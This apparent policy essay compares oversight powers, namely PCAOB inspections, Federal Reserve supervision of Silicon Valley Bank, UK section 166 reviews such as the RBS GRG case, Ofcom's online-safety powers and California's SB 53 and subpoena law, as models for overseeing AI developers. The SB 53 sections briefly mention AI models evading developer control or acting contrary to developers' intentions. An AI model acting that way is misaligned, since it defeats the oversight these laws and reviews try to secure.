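An attempt in Congress to abolish the board failed in 2025, but the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget, has since reshaped it. After removing the previous chair, the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis to the post in January 2026, according to Finance News Network's *SEC Appoints New Leadership to Audit Watchdog*. Logothetis had spent 40 years at EY. The SEC (2026) also cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The board brought fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, as Mondaq's *PCAOB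 Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* notes. In August 2026 it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

Some of the PCAOB's enforcement work may move to the SEC, which is setting up its own group for auditing cases. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) describes this as a possible sign that the SEC will become the main enforcer against auditors. A reasonable argument for the shift is that the PCAOB must keep its investigations confidential until they end, while the SEC does not have the same restriction. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that firms drag out PCAOB cases to delay the publicity.

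Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the quality-control standard on which he plans to base the new inspections. A firm's system affects all of its audits, while file reviews cover only a sample, so this shift in focus could prevent more bad audits. But inspectors would see less of the evidence auditors gathered about companies. Investors could also lose information, because findings about individual audits are public and criticisms of quality control usually are not. The board asked in April how its reports should change under the new approach, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

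The board is expanding in some areas. Logothetis wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms by early 2027. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units in November 2026, including one for international cases. The board's powers abroad remain in dispute even where no foreign government blocks their use. *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (Perera, 2026) reports that three accountants based in Southeast Asia sued the board that same month for demanding that they fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions.

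## Bank examiners and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

US bank examiners can examine a bank itself and tell it what to fix, even if they don't suspect a breach. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, see a company only through its auditor's papers. Some people want regulators to have powers like the bank examiners' over AI developers. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), examiners had found serious weaknesses by November 2021. None of the findings they issued that month had been resolved when the bank failed in March 2023.

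### What examiners may demand

The oldest of these powers dates from the National Bank Act of 1864. Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code covers national banks, which have a federal charter. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads a federal agency called the OCC, appoints the examiners and decides how often they visit. They may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. They also examine affiliated companies as far as necessary to understand their dealings with the bank. If an affiliate refuses, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, which is a small sum for a large bank. The bank can also forfeit all its rights and franchises, which it needs to operate.

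Other agencies examine state-chartered banks under separate statutes. SVB had a California charter and belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco examined it together with California's financial regulator.

How the Federal Reserve supervises a bank depends on the bank's size. It assigns a bank with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion a single point of contact, who arranges periodic examinations and monitors the bank between them. A bank with more than $100 billion has a dedicated team that monitors it all year. The team meets managers regularly, reads the reports they use to run the business, and takes part in "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

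An auditor of Silicon Valley Bank's accounts would have checked whether the bank had valued its bonds as accounting rules require, while an examiner could ask whether the bank would survive if interest rates rose and depositors left. An auditor's work ends in an opinion, but an examiner can return at any time, examine other parts of the bank, and require it to change how it operates.

### Ratings, findings and secrecy

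Examiners grade each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Liquidity is the ability to pay out cash when customers and lenders want it. The Federal Reserve also rates the parent companies of large banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, using a four-grade scale whose lowest two grades are both levels of "deficient".

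Examiners record specific problems in formal findings. A "matter requiring attention" is a problem the bank must correct, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. If the problems are serious, the regulator can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which the bank agrees to fix them. Regulators can also take stronger measures by issuing cease-and-desist orders, imposing fines or, in extreme cases, ending the bank's deposit insurance.

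Almost all of this supervision is secret. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review of SVB describes the release of the bank's supervisory records as an exception justified by the failure. The OCC did not publish its internal manual on matters requiring attention until August 2026, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). Banks have a particular need for secrecy, because news of a bad rating could start a run. But shareholders and depositors cannot press a bank to fix faults that only its examiners know about. Under Section 481, if a national bank has not followed the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may publish the examination report after giving 90 days' notice. That power did not cover SVB, which was not a national bank.

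### What examiners saw at SVB

SVB served technology and life-science companies and the venture capitalists who funded them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. Most of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. SVB invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It could wait for the bonds to mature if depositors stayed, but would have to sell at a loss if too many left.

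From 2017 to 2021, examiners rated Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) satisfactory in every category except liquidity, which they rated strong. Scheduled hours for supervising the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. One examiner might cover interest rates, the bond portfolio and liquidity in two or three weeks. SVB had been breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The breaches were evident in the annual examinations for 2020, 2021 and 2022, but examiners raised their concerns about interest-rate risk only as written advice or spoken observations, which did not oblige the bank to act.

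A larger team took over supervision of SVB after the bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021. The San Francisco Fed got approval for 20 staff, up from about eight, and had 15 in place by December 2022. The new team's first liquidity examination led to six findings on 2 November 2021, 16 months before the run, which described several of the weaknesses that made the run so destructive. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* summarises the findings. SVB's stress test, which simulated how much cash it would need in a crisis, assumed that trouble would develop gradually. The bank had also compared its depositors with those of unsuitable peers and had not properly tested its emergency sources of funding.

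In May 2022 the examiners added three urgent findings that the board, the risk-management programme and the internal auditors were ineffective. In August they downgraded governance and controls to "Deficient-1", the first downgrade since at least 2017, but still rated liquidity satisfactory.

By then SVB had built a better stress test in response to the November findings. At the end of August, the test showed that the bank was about $18 billion short of the liquid assets it would need to survive 30 days of stress. At the end of September, it was about $23 billion short for 90 days. Both SVB and its examiners called the 30-day gap "operational", because they blamed it on poor arrangements for raising cash against the bank's bonds. The Federal Reserve later concluded that SVB had apparently broken a binding liquidity rule and that examiners should have ordered it to raise more cash immediately.

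In October SVB changed its assumptions instead, which reduced the cash it appeared to need over 30 days by about $13 billion. Examiners had got the bank to measure its liquidity problem properly, but they did not stop this change. They knew about it and planned to assess it in 2023. SVB had done something similar in April, when it made its interest-rate risk look smaller by assuming that deposits would stay longer. It was also removing its hedges against rising rates.

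Examiners postponed a full examination of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to make time for work on governance and liquidity. They issued their first formal finding on interest-rate risk in November 2022, after SVB's model had predicted rising interest income while actual income fell. On 1 December 2022, the team warned senior officials in a memo that liquidity was SVB's greatest risk in a recession and that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. In January 2023, officials discussing SVB's ratings thought its liquidity rating could go either up or down, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

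### The run

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have amounted to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

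SVB could not raise cash quickly against its bonds. It had pledged little collateral to the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and had not tested its ability to borrow there in 2022. California closed the bank on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve thinks that better preparation would probably not have saved SVB but could have made its failure more orderly.

SVB and its parent had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as comparable firms. Twelve of them required immediate attention. The total probably makes the examiners' earlier work look better than it was, because 24 of the 31 findings dated from August 2021 or later, after the new team had arrived. If examiners had looked as hard in 2019, they might have found many of the same problems while the bank was a third of the size.

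### Why the examiners did not force a correction

In the cover letter to the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers and board first, but admitted that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". There are several explanations for the supervisors' failure, and more than one can be true.

The best-documented problem with the bank's supervision is slow escalation. The new supervisory team considered a downgrade in November 2021, but its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials decided they needed more evidence. Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington allowed the team to delay the ratings by six months. Under the rules, some enforcement action was presumed to follow the August 2022 downgrade, so the San Francisco Fed and California's bank regulator began to draft a memorandum of understanding. It was still a draft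 more than seven months later. Several offices had to approve the text, and some officials wanted to see whether the next examinations would add to it.

A quicker memorandum might not have saved SVB. By late 2022 interest rates had risen and the bonds had lost much of their value, so the bank would have had to take losses or raise new capital to repair its finances. November 2021 was a much better time to insist on repairs, because SVB could still have sold bonds without such heavy losses. Examiners already had the six liquidity findings by then, but they did not connect SVB's poor liquidity management with a possible liquidity shortage.

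Supervisory culture may explain some of the hesitation. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting, although no formal policy required it. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not support it. Senior officials also worried that examiners would impose large-bank standards on SVB before it reached $100 billion in assets. This evidence calls for some caution because the staff were explaining their own inaction. Michael Barr, who led the review, had also taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so the criticism fell mainly on his predecessor's policies. The review says the effect of supervisory culture is difficult to judge, but in the case of the memorandum, examiners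 had a remedy in mind and gave it up.

The review also cites weaker rules as a cause. A 2018 law relaxed the requirements for medium-sized banks, and the Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Its reported capital would also have been $1.9 billion lower in December, because it would have had to count losses on some of its bonds. The review notes, however, that SVB might have kept its size or foreign business below the old thresholds to avoid these requirements.

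American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes the emphasis on the 2018 law and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises. Both hurt SVB, but every bank faced them, so they cannot explain why SVB was so much more exposed than others. SVB apparently broke a rule that did apply to it, the 30-day liquidity requirement, and its examiners treated the breach as an operational matter. This is the better objection to blaming the rules, because stricter ones would have helped only if someone had enforced them.

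Written testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that examiners had come to act like management consultants and needed to focus on the core risks to a bank's finances. The list of open findings partly supports this, since at least a dozen of the 31 concerned computer systems and data security and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But six concerned liquidity, and the findings about the board and risk management identified the people and procedures that had let the financial risks grow. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) placed more weight on the years before 2021 and found that supervision of SVB as a regional bank had not evolved with the bank's risks.

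### Narrower grounds for findings

US regulators have since moved towards the view that examiners should focus on financial risks. In October 2025, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, proposed new limits on examiners' findings. They adopted the limits on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

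Under the rule, an examiner can issue a matter requiring attention for a practice that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The practice must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be reasonably expected, under current or foreseeable conditions, to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can also issue a finding for a violation of banking law, but the agencies intend to do this only for substantive violations, such as repeated breaches or self-dealing by insiders. Examiners can offer only suggestions about weak policies and procedures that do not meet these criteria.

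The rule sets a higher standard for finding an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main grounds for formal enforcement. The practice must be "likely" to cause material harm or a material risk to the insurance fund if it continues, unless the harm has already happened.

In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC say that examiners and banks should put material financial risks ahead of policies, processes and documentation. They cite Silicon Valley Bank as an example of why examiners need to focus on financial weaknesses. The agencies also want consistent standards across the country and more freedom for boards to make ordinary business decisions.

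Critics of the proposal feared that examiners would have to wait too long to act. They argued that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, that a bank might neglect its controls to improve its results, and that intervention often comes too late once serious harm is likely. The agencies replied that examiners need only reasonably expect harm to make an early finding, and that critics had not demonstrated the link between procedures and later losses. They also said examiners would have caught SVB's problems under the new standard, because they could reasonably have foreseen a sharp rise in interest rates throughout 2022.

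That is convincing for SVB's bonds, and probably for its untested emergency funding, since the agencies give inadequate funding arrangements as an example of a risk to the insurance fund. It is less convincing for the May 2022 findings about the board and internal audit. When officials downgraded SVB's governance that August, they agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be threatened, partly because its financial results were still satisfactory. They would therefore have found it hard to show that material harm was reasonably foreseeable. Having to gather more proof had already slowed them down under the old standard.

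A bank must correct a matter requiring attention, but under the rule, failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To take enforcement action, the regulator must separately prove the likely harm or find another legal ground. The rule does not bind the Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, but Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

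## Reviews ordered by UK regulators and paid for by the company

The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank were public officials, and for years there were too few of them. UK financial regulators can also order a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". Parliament has since given Ofcom, the communications regulator, a similar power over online services.

### How a section 166 review works

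Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives two regulators the power to order these reviews. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Either can order a report on any matter about which it could demand information or documents, which covers anything it reasonably needs to know to do its job. It does not have to suspect a breach. The review can also cover other companies in the firm's group.

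Usually the firm proposes an expert, the regulator approves the choice, and the firm signs the contract. The regulator can also appoint the expert itself. According to *Reports by skilled persons* (2019), a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, the FCA may do this when a matter is urgent or sensitive, or when one review covers several firms. The expert can be an accountant, a lawyer, an actuary or someone else with the right technical skills. The FCA normally discusses the scope, likely cost and choice of expert with the firm first, but it makes the final decision on all three.

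The firm must give the expert all reasonable assistance, including access to its records during business hours, explanations of those records, and permission to get information directly from its auditor. Past and present suppliers must also help. That duty would have been useful at Wirecard, where the important evidence was outside the company. If anyone refuses, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction. Nobody has to hand over legally privileged material.

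An expert appointed by the FCA reports to it directly, but one hired by the firm normally reports through the firm, which can comment in writing before the FCA receives the report. To help stop the firm from controlling what the FCA learns, the contract must allow the expert to tell the FCA about likely breaches of the rules, and the firm cannot remove that term without the FCA's consent. The FCA can also ask for earlier drafts, working papers and source data, although it says it does not usually need them.

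### Numbers and costs

The FCA ordered 31 of these reviews in the financial year 2025/26. It appointed the expert in five and the firm did in 26. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews, followed by controls and risk management with eight. Most of the firms were too small to have a dedicated FCA supervision team, so the reviews seem to be partly a substitute for closer supervision. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* lists another eight ordered between April and June 2026, and the FCA left the firm to contract the expert in all of them.

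The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, or about £2.5 million each. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) puts the total for three reviews of insurance businesses at £624,784, or about £208,000 each, which leaves an average of about £2.9 million for the other 16. A large bank can easily afford that, but a review may burden a small firm more than many fines would, even if the expert finds nothing wrong.

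### The review of RBS's Global Restructuring Group

The best-known section 166 review concerned the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and its Global Restructuring Group (GRG), a unit that handled business customers in financial trouble. In November 2013 the businessman Lawrence Tomlinson published a report accusing the bank of pushing viable companies into difficulty and profiting from their distress. In May 2014 the FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory, supported by the accounting firm Mazars, to investigate, and RBS had to pay for the review.

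The FCA's *Final Summary* (2017) describes the review, in which Promontory had to find out whether GRG had treated small and medium-sized businesses badly between 2008 and 2013 and, if so, whether this was widespread or systematic. If it was, the FCA could order a second phase to establish the causes and what RBS's managers had known. The FCA set the scope, commented on the methods and the draft report, and observed some of the panels that judged individual cases, but it left the findings to Promontory.

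Promontory examined the cases of 207 customers, made up of a representative sample of 178 and another 29 chosen from people who had contacted Tomlinson. The evidence on a typical customer filled about ten binders. RBS handed over almost 1.5 million pages and 270,000 emails, and Promontory also met just over half of the customers and more than 50 GRG staff. It usually could not interview former employees. The case files showed what staff had actually done for each customer, while RBS's published policies described GRG's aim of returning customers to financial health.

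Promontory found inappropriate treatment in 86% of the 207 cases. That figure needs some care, because it includes the 29 cases that were not chosen at random and counts any inappropriate act, however small its effect. The representative sample gives a better idea of the harm:

- 34% of the businesses were clearly not viable when they entered GRG.
- Of the remaining businesses, 92% had experienced some inappropriate treatment.
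- In 16% of these potentially viable cases, or 11% of the whole sample, the bank's actions had probably caused material financial distress.

If the last figure holds for all 5,900 businesses that entered GRG in those years, the bank seriously harmed about 650 of them. But the estimate is based on only about 20 cases, and Promontory said it could rarely trace a particular outcome clearly to the bank's actions.

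Promontory most often criticised pricing (57% of cases) and how the bank explained the transfer to GRG (55%). It also found failings in complaint handling in a quarter of cases. GRG had set its staff a target of "zero justifiable complaints", which gave them a reason not to record any. No more than one in ten customers had returned to ordinary banking by the end of the period.

Promontory did not uphold Tomlinson's most serious allegations. It found that RBS had not engineered customers' transfers to GRG, and that those customers had already shown clear signs of financial trouble. But it confirmed that the bank had treated customers badly in other ways. Promontory had been asked to test specific accusations against a powerful bank, and its mixed findings count in favour of the method.

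### How RBS responded

RBS disputed many of the findings. Tony Boorman, Promontory's managing director, told MPs that the bank had been "unduly defensive" and that this had slowed the work, according to the Treasury Committee's *RBS’ Global Restructuring Group and its treatment of SMEs* (2018). He accepted that RBS had made great efforts to find information, but its systems held no single file for each customer. The FCA had expected results by the end of 2015, but Promontory delivered a draft in April 2016 and the final report that September. Between the draft and the final report, RBS asked for changes that went beyond factual corrections, and Promontory refused to make them.

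In November 2016 RBS apologised and set aside about £400 million for refunds and a new complaints process. It offered 3,500 customers £115 million in refunds of complex fees, according to RBS's *Refund of complex fees and the GRG complaints process*. By July 2018 the bank had decided 803 complaints through the new process, upheld 370 at least in part, and offered about £10 million for direct losses. A retired judge who heard appeals had awarded another £38,000. The refunds were voluntary, but RBS would probably not have offered them in 2016 without the review.

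Promontory believed that its findings met the conditions for the second phase. The FCA opened its own investigation instead of ordering one. In 2019 the FCA confirmed that it would take no action against RBS or its senior managers. Lending to businesses was largely unregulated, so the FCA had no power to discipline anyone for most of what GRG had done. Bloomberg's *RBS, Executives Are Out of FCA Reach Following GRG Scandal* (2019) quotes the investigation report on the "absence of regulatory rules" against which to measure senior managers' performance.

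Promontory had not needed such rules, because it compared GRG's conduct with the bank's own policies and with what most people would consider fair and reasonable. A regulator can therefore commission a review of practices that detailed rules don't yet cover, as is roughly the case for much of AI safety. But it may then be unable to punish what the reviewer finds. Since the RBS case, the UK has made senior managers of financial firms accountable for unregulated activities too.

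### The fight over publication

The FCA published a short summary of the report in November 2016 and promised a fuller account. By September 2017 the report had leaked, and Nicky Morgan, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, demanded that the FCA publish all of it (Greig-Smith, 2017). The FCA produced a much longer summary that autumn, but left out Promontory's findings about what managers had known or should have known, arguably the ones the public most wanted to see.

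The FCA had two legal reasons to be cautious about publishing the report. Section 348 of the 2000 Act makes it a crime to disclose confidential information without the consent of the people who provided it and those it concerns. The FCA also had to give anyone criticised in the report a fair chance to reply before publication. Promontory wanted the whole report published, with redactions where necessary. The FCA's original instructions had required a report that could be published without disclosing confidential information, and Boorman thought his team had largely achieved this.

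RBS dropped its objection at a committee hearing on 30 January 2018. The FCA was then "content to publish", according to its *Statement on RBS’s Global Restructuring Group*, but it still needed other people's consent and did not intend to ask for it until it had finished its investigation. The committee refused to wait and used Parliament's power to call for papers, giving the FCA until 16 February to publish the report or hand it over. The FCA's chief executive, in a letter to Morgan (*RBS Global Restructuring Group (GRG)*, 2018), warned the committee to consider the precedent of publishing a document that the regulator could not lawfully publish itself. The FCA failed to obtain the consents and sent the committee the 361-page report (Chen, 2018, *FCA sends RBS report to committee but declines to publish*). MPs published it unredacted on 20 February.

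RBS had argued in its defence that only a few people were involved in a memo called "Just Hit Budget", which urged staff to let customers "hang themselves". But the full report said that the memo was "widely circulated", according to City A.M.'s *Treasury Select Committee publishes full “disgraceful” report into RBS’ restructuring unit*. The public learned this almost four years after the FCA had ordered the review, and only because the report was leaked and the Treasury Select Committee persisted. Most section 166 reports stay confidential. The FCA had real reasons for secrecy, but the secrecy meant that customers pursuing complaints against RBS could not officially see the best evidence about how it had treated them.

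### Who chooses the reviewer

A commissioned review gives the regulator expertise at little cost to itself. The FCA spent £40,722.68 on preparing and overseeing the RBS review, according to City A.M.'s *How much the Financial Conduct Authority spent on its RBS GRG*. The FCA says its later investigation of the bank, which its own staff carried out, had cost £524,089 by October 2018. The two figures may not count staff time in the same way, but the difference helps explain the appeal of making the firm pay.

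The main weakness of these reviews is the reviewer's independence. The company under review usually hires the expert itself, and only 11 consultancies and accounting firms carried out all the reviews in 2025/26. They also advise financial firms, which is the conflict of interest that Stein and colleagues describe. The FCA checks for conflicts of interest before it approves an expert, but its guidance allows it to approve even the company's own auditor if that would save money. If the state assigned the reviewer, an idea also found in plans for AI audits, the company could no longer choose, but the reviewer would still have a conflict of interest from advising financial firms.

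In August 2015, while Promontory was working on the RBS review, it paid $15 million to settle with New York's financial regulator over its work for another bank, Standard Chartered. The Herald reported that Promontory acknowledged falling short of the regulator's requirements for consultants, and that RBS's former customers questioned its independence. Nevertheless, its report on RBS was highly critical, and Promontory resisted the bank's attempts to change the findings. This is some evidence that direct appointment by the regulator works, although one case cannot show how Promontory would have behaved if RBS had hired it.

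### Ofcom's powers over online services

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media sites, search engines and similar services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. As under AI safety laws, each company writes its own risk assessment and the regulator has to judge its quality. The Act gives Ofcom several ways to examine the practices behind these assessments.

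Ofcom can send a company a binding information notice, and can require it to run a test or let officials watch remotely as its systems and algorithms operate. Under section 104, Ofcom can appoint a skilled person or require the company to appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. As under section 166, the company pays and must assist, but the grounds for a review are narrower. The review must help Ofcom assess a possible breach, or understand the risk of one and how to reduce it. Schedule 12 also lets Ofcom enter and inspect premises and issue an audit notice, which can require a company to let officials inspect documents and equipment, observe how it runs the service, and interview staff. Fines for breaches can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ignoring an information notice can also be a crime.

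Information notices have already led to the discovery of some false statements, though Ofcom did not always find the errors itself. In March 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, £1.05 million under an earlier law on video-sharing platforms. The company had told Ofcom that its facial age check required further proof of age from anyone who appeared to be under 23, when the real threshold was 20. The company reported the mistake itself. Ofcom could punish the wrong answer because it had asked a precise question, but it had not detected the error from the written answer alone. A skilled person who checked the settings could have found it.

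Ofcom asked the US-based message board 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for information about its worldwide revenue, but 4chan did not answer. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days while it continued to withhold the information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that the demands violated American free-speech rights, and its lawyers said it would not pay the fine.

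A company with no staff, premises or assets in the UK has little reason to fear a British fine. Ofcom's inspectors cannot enter an office in the United States, and a skilled person can do little without the company's cooperation. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms withdraw their services or internet providers block a site. Like the US threat to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares, these measures work only if the company values access to the market. Large AI developers have more to lose than 4chan because they have customers and often offices in the UK, but many of the logs and employees a reviewer would need are abroad.

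As of late 2026, no UK statute gives a regulator an equivalent power over frontier developers as such. Ofcom can use its powers on an AI company that runs a service covered by the Online Safety Act, and the FCA can order a review of how a bank uses AI. Neither can commission a general review of how a developer trains its models, tests them for dangerous capabilities or monitors its internal agents. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it needs the developers' agreement to do so.

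## California's disclosure law and the subpoena to OpenAI

California's disclosure law, SB 53, does not let officials examine whether frontier developers' safety reports are true. Nor can the state send an expert into a developer and make the developer pay, as a UK regulator can with a bank. To investigate what had gone wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to use the investigative subpoena, a much older and more general power. He says OpenAI gave him very little, and he sued on 16 November 2026.

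### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a different safety bill (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which Faegre Drinker (2025) illustrates with a danger to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The statutory definition is narrower, because the harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

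The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies have to produce several kinds of document:

| Document | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year; a material change must go online, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
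| Model report | On or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
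| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A large developer must also follow its own framework, so a promise that used to be voluntary becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. But the company can later weaken the promise if it gives its reasons.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company claimed to monitor 99% of its agents' actions but had invented the figure, the claim would probably break the law. A figure that was accurate only because the company had left out its test runs would be a harder case.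 The attorney general could argue that it was misleading, and the company could answer that excluding the test runs was reasonable.

The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Even the maximum is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue that qualifies a developer as "large", so a single violation would have little financial effect on such a company.

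### What the law leaves out

SB 53 as enacted does not let officials enter a developer's offices, question its staff, run its models or demand the test results behind a report. It does not require outside audits either, though the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required them annually. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, and a large developer must state in each model report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

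Dividing the work between two agencies adds to the difficulty. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods, receives the confidential filings, and the attorney general enforces the law. The two can share incident reports, but SB 53 does not expressly give either one the power to send a summary back and ask for the evidence behind it.

Two other provisions help an investigator indirectly. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the originals should still exist if an investigator subpoenas them. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such an employee could tell him which documents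 to request.

People outside government can partly check a company's compliance using only its published documents. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as posing a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that at that risk level, the company's framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not.

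The group found the apparent contradiction using only the framework and the model's safety report. But those documents could not show how autonomous the model was, or whether anyone at OpenAI had read the framework that way before the release. An investigator would want the internal test results and the messages in which staff discussed the decision.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

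The larger difference is that New York is creating an office for frontier AI, while California has no specialist body of this kind. The office will be part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a statement with the office that identifies the company and its owners, and must contribute to the office's costs. The office can also make rules and will report publicly on its work. Its staff will read developers' filings every quarter, so they should learn fairly quickly which answers look odd.

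Still, the Act gives this office no express right to inspect a laboratory or test a model. Its staff may be able to obtain more detail by writing rules about what developers must disclose, but they would still rely on what developers report. It is unclear whether the department could use its wider investigative powers, which the state designed for financial companies, to investigate an AI developer. New York's attorney general has clearer authority to investigate, since state law already lets that office subpoena businesses it suspects of repeated fraud or illegality.

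### The attorney general's subpoena

California's equivalent provisions start at section 11180 of the Government Code. They let the head of any state department, including the attorney general as head of the Department of Justice, investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The attorney general can demand documents, put written questions to a company and summon people to testify under oath.

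Section 11181 allows investigators to inspect books, records and similar items. They can read and copy the log of an AI agent's actions, but the section does not clearly entitle them to watch the monitoring system run. An official might try to argue that a file of model weights is also a record. Even if a court agreed, the state would need the computers and expertise to analyze it.

The attorney general does not need evidence of wrongdoing to use this power. In the leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier court decree. The companies objected that the agency was fishing for evidence. The US Supreme Court sided with the FTC and compared an agency's investigative power to that of a grand jury, which can act on mere suspicion or simply to make sure that nobody is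 breaking the law. A demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. California's Supreme Court applied the same test to subpoenas under section 11180 in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).

SB 53 therefore gives the attorney general more power to investigate than its text suggests. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the attorney general can investigate possible violations. In principle, Bonta could subpoena the records behind any developer's claims about its framework without first showing that the company had lied. The California Department of Justice would need staff who could understand those records. In late 2025, Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With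 New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

The attorney general's subpoena power is weak when a company holds back. The company can object that a request is too broad, withhold material covered by attorney-client privilege, ask for protection for trade secrets, or hand over documents slowly. The attorney general cannot fine it for any of this. He has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the judge. A company with good lawyers can delay for months this way with few consequences. Ofcom's powers are stronger, since ignoring one of its information notices can be a crime.

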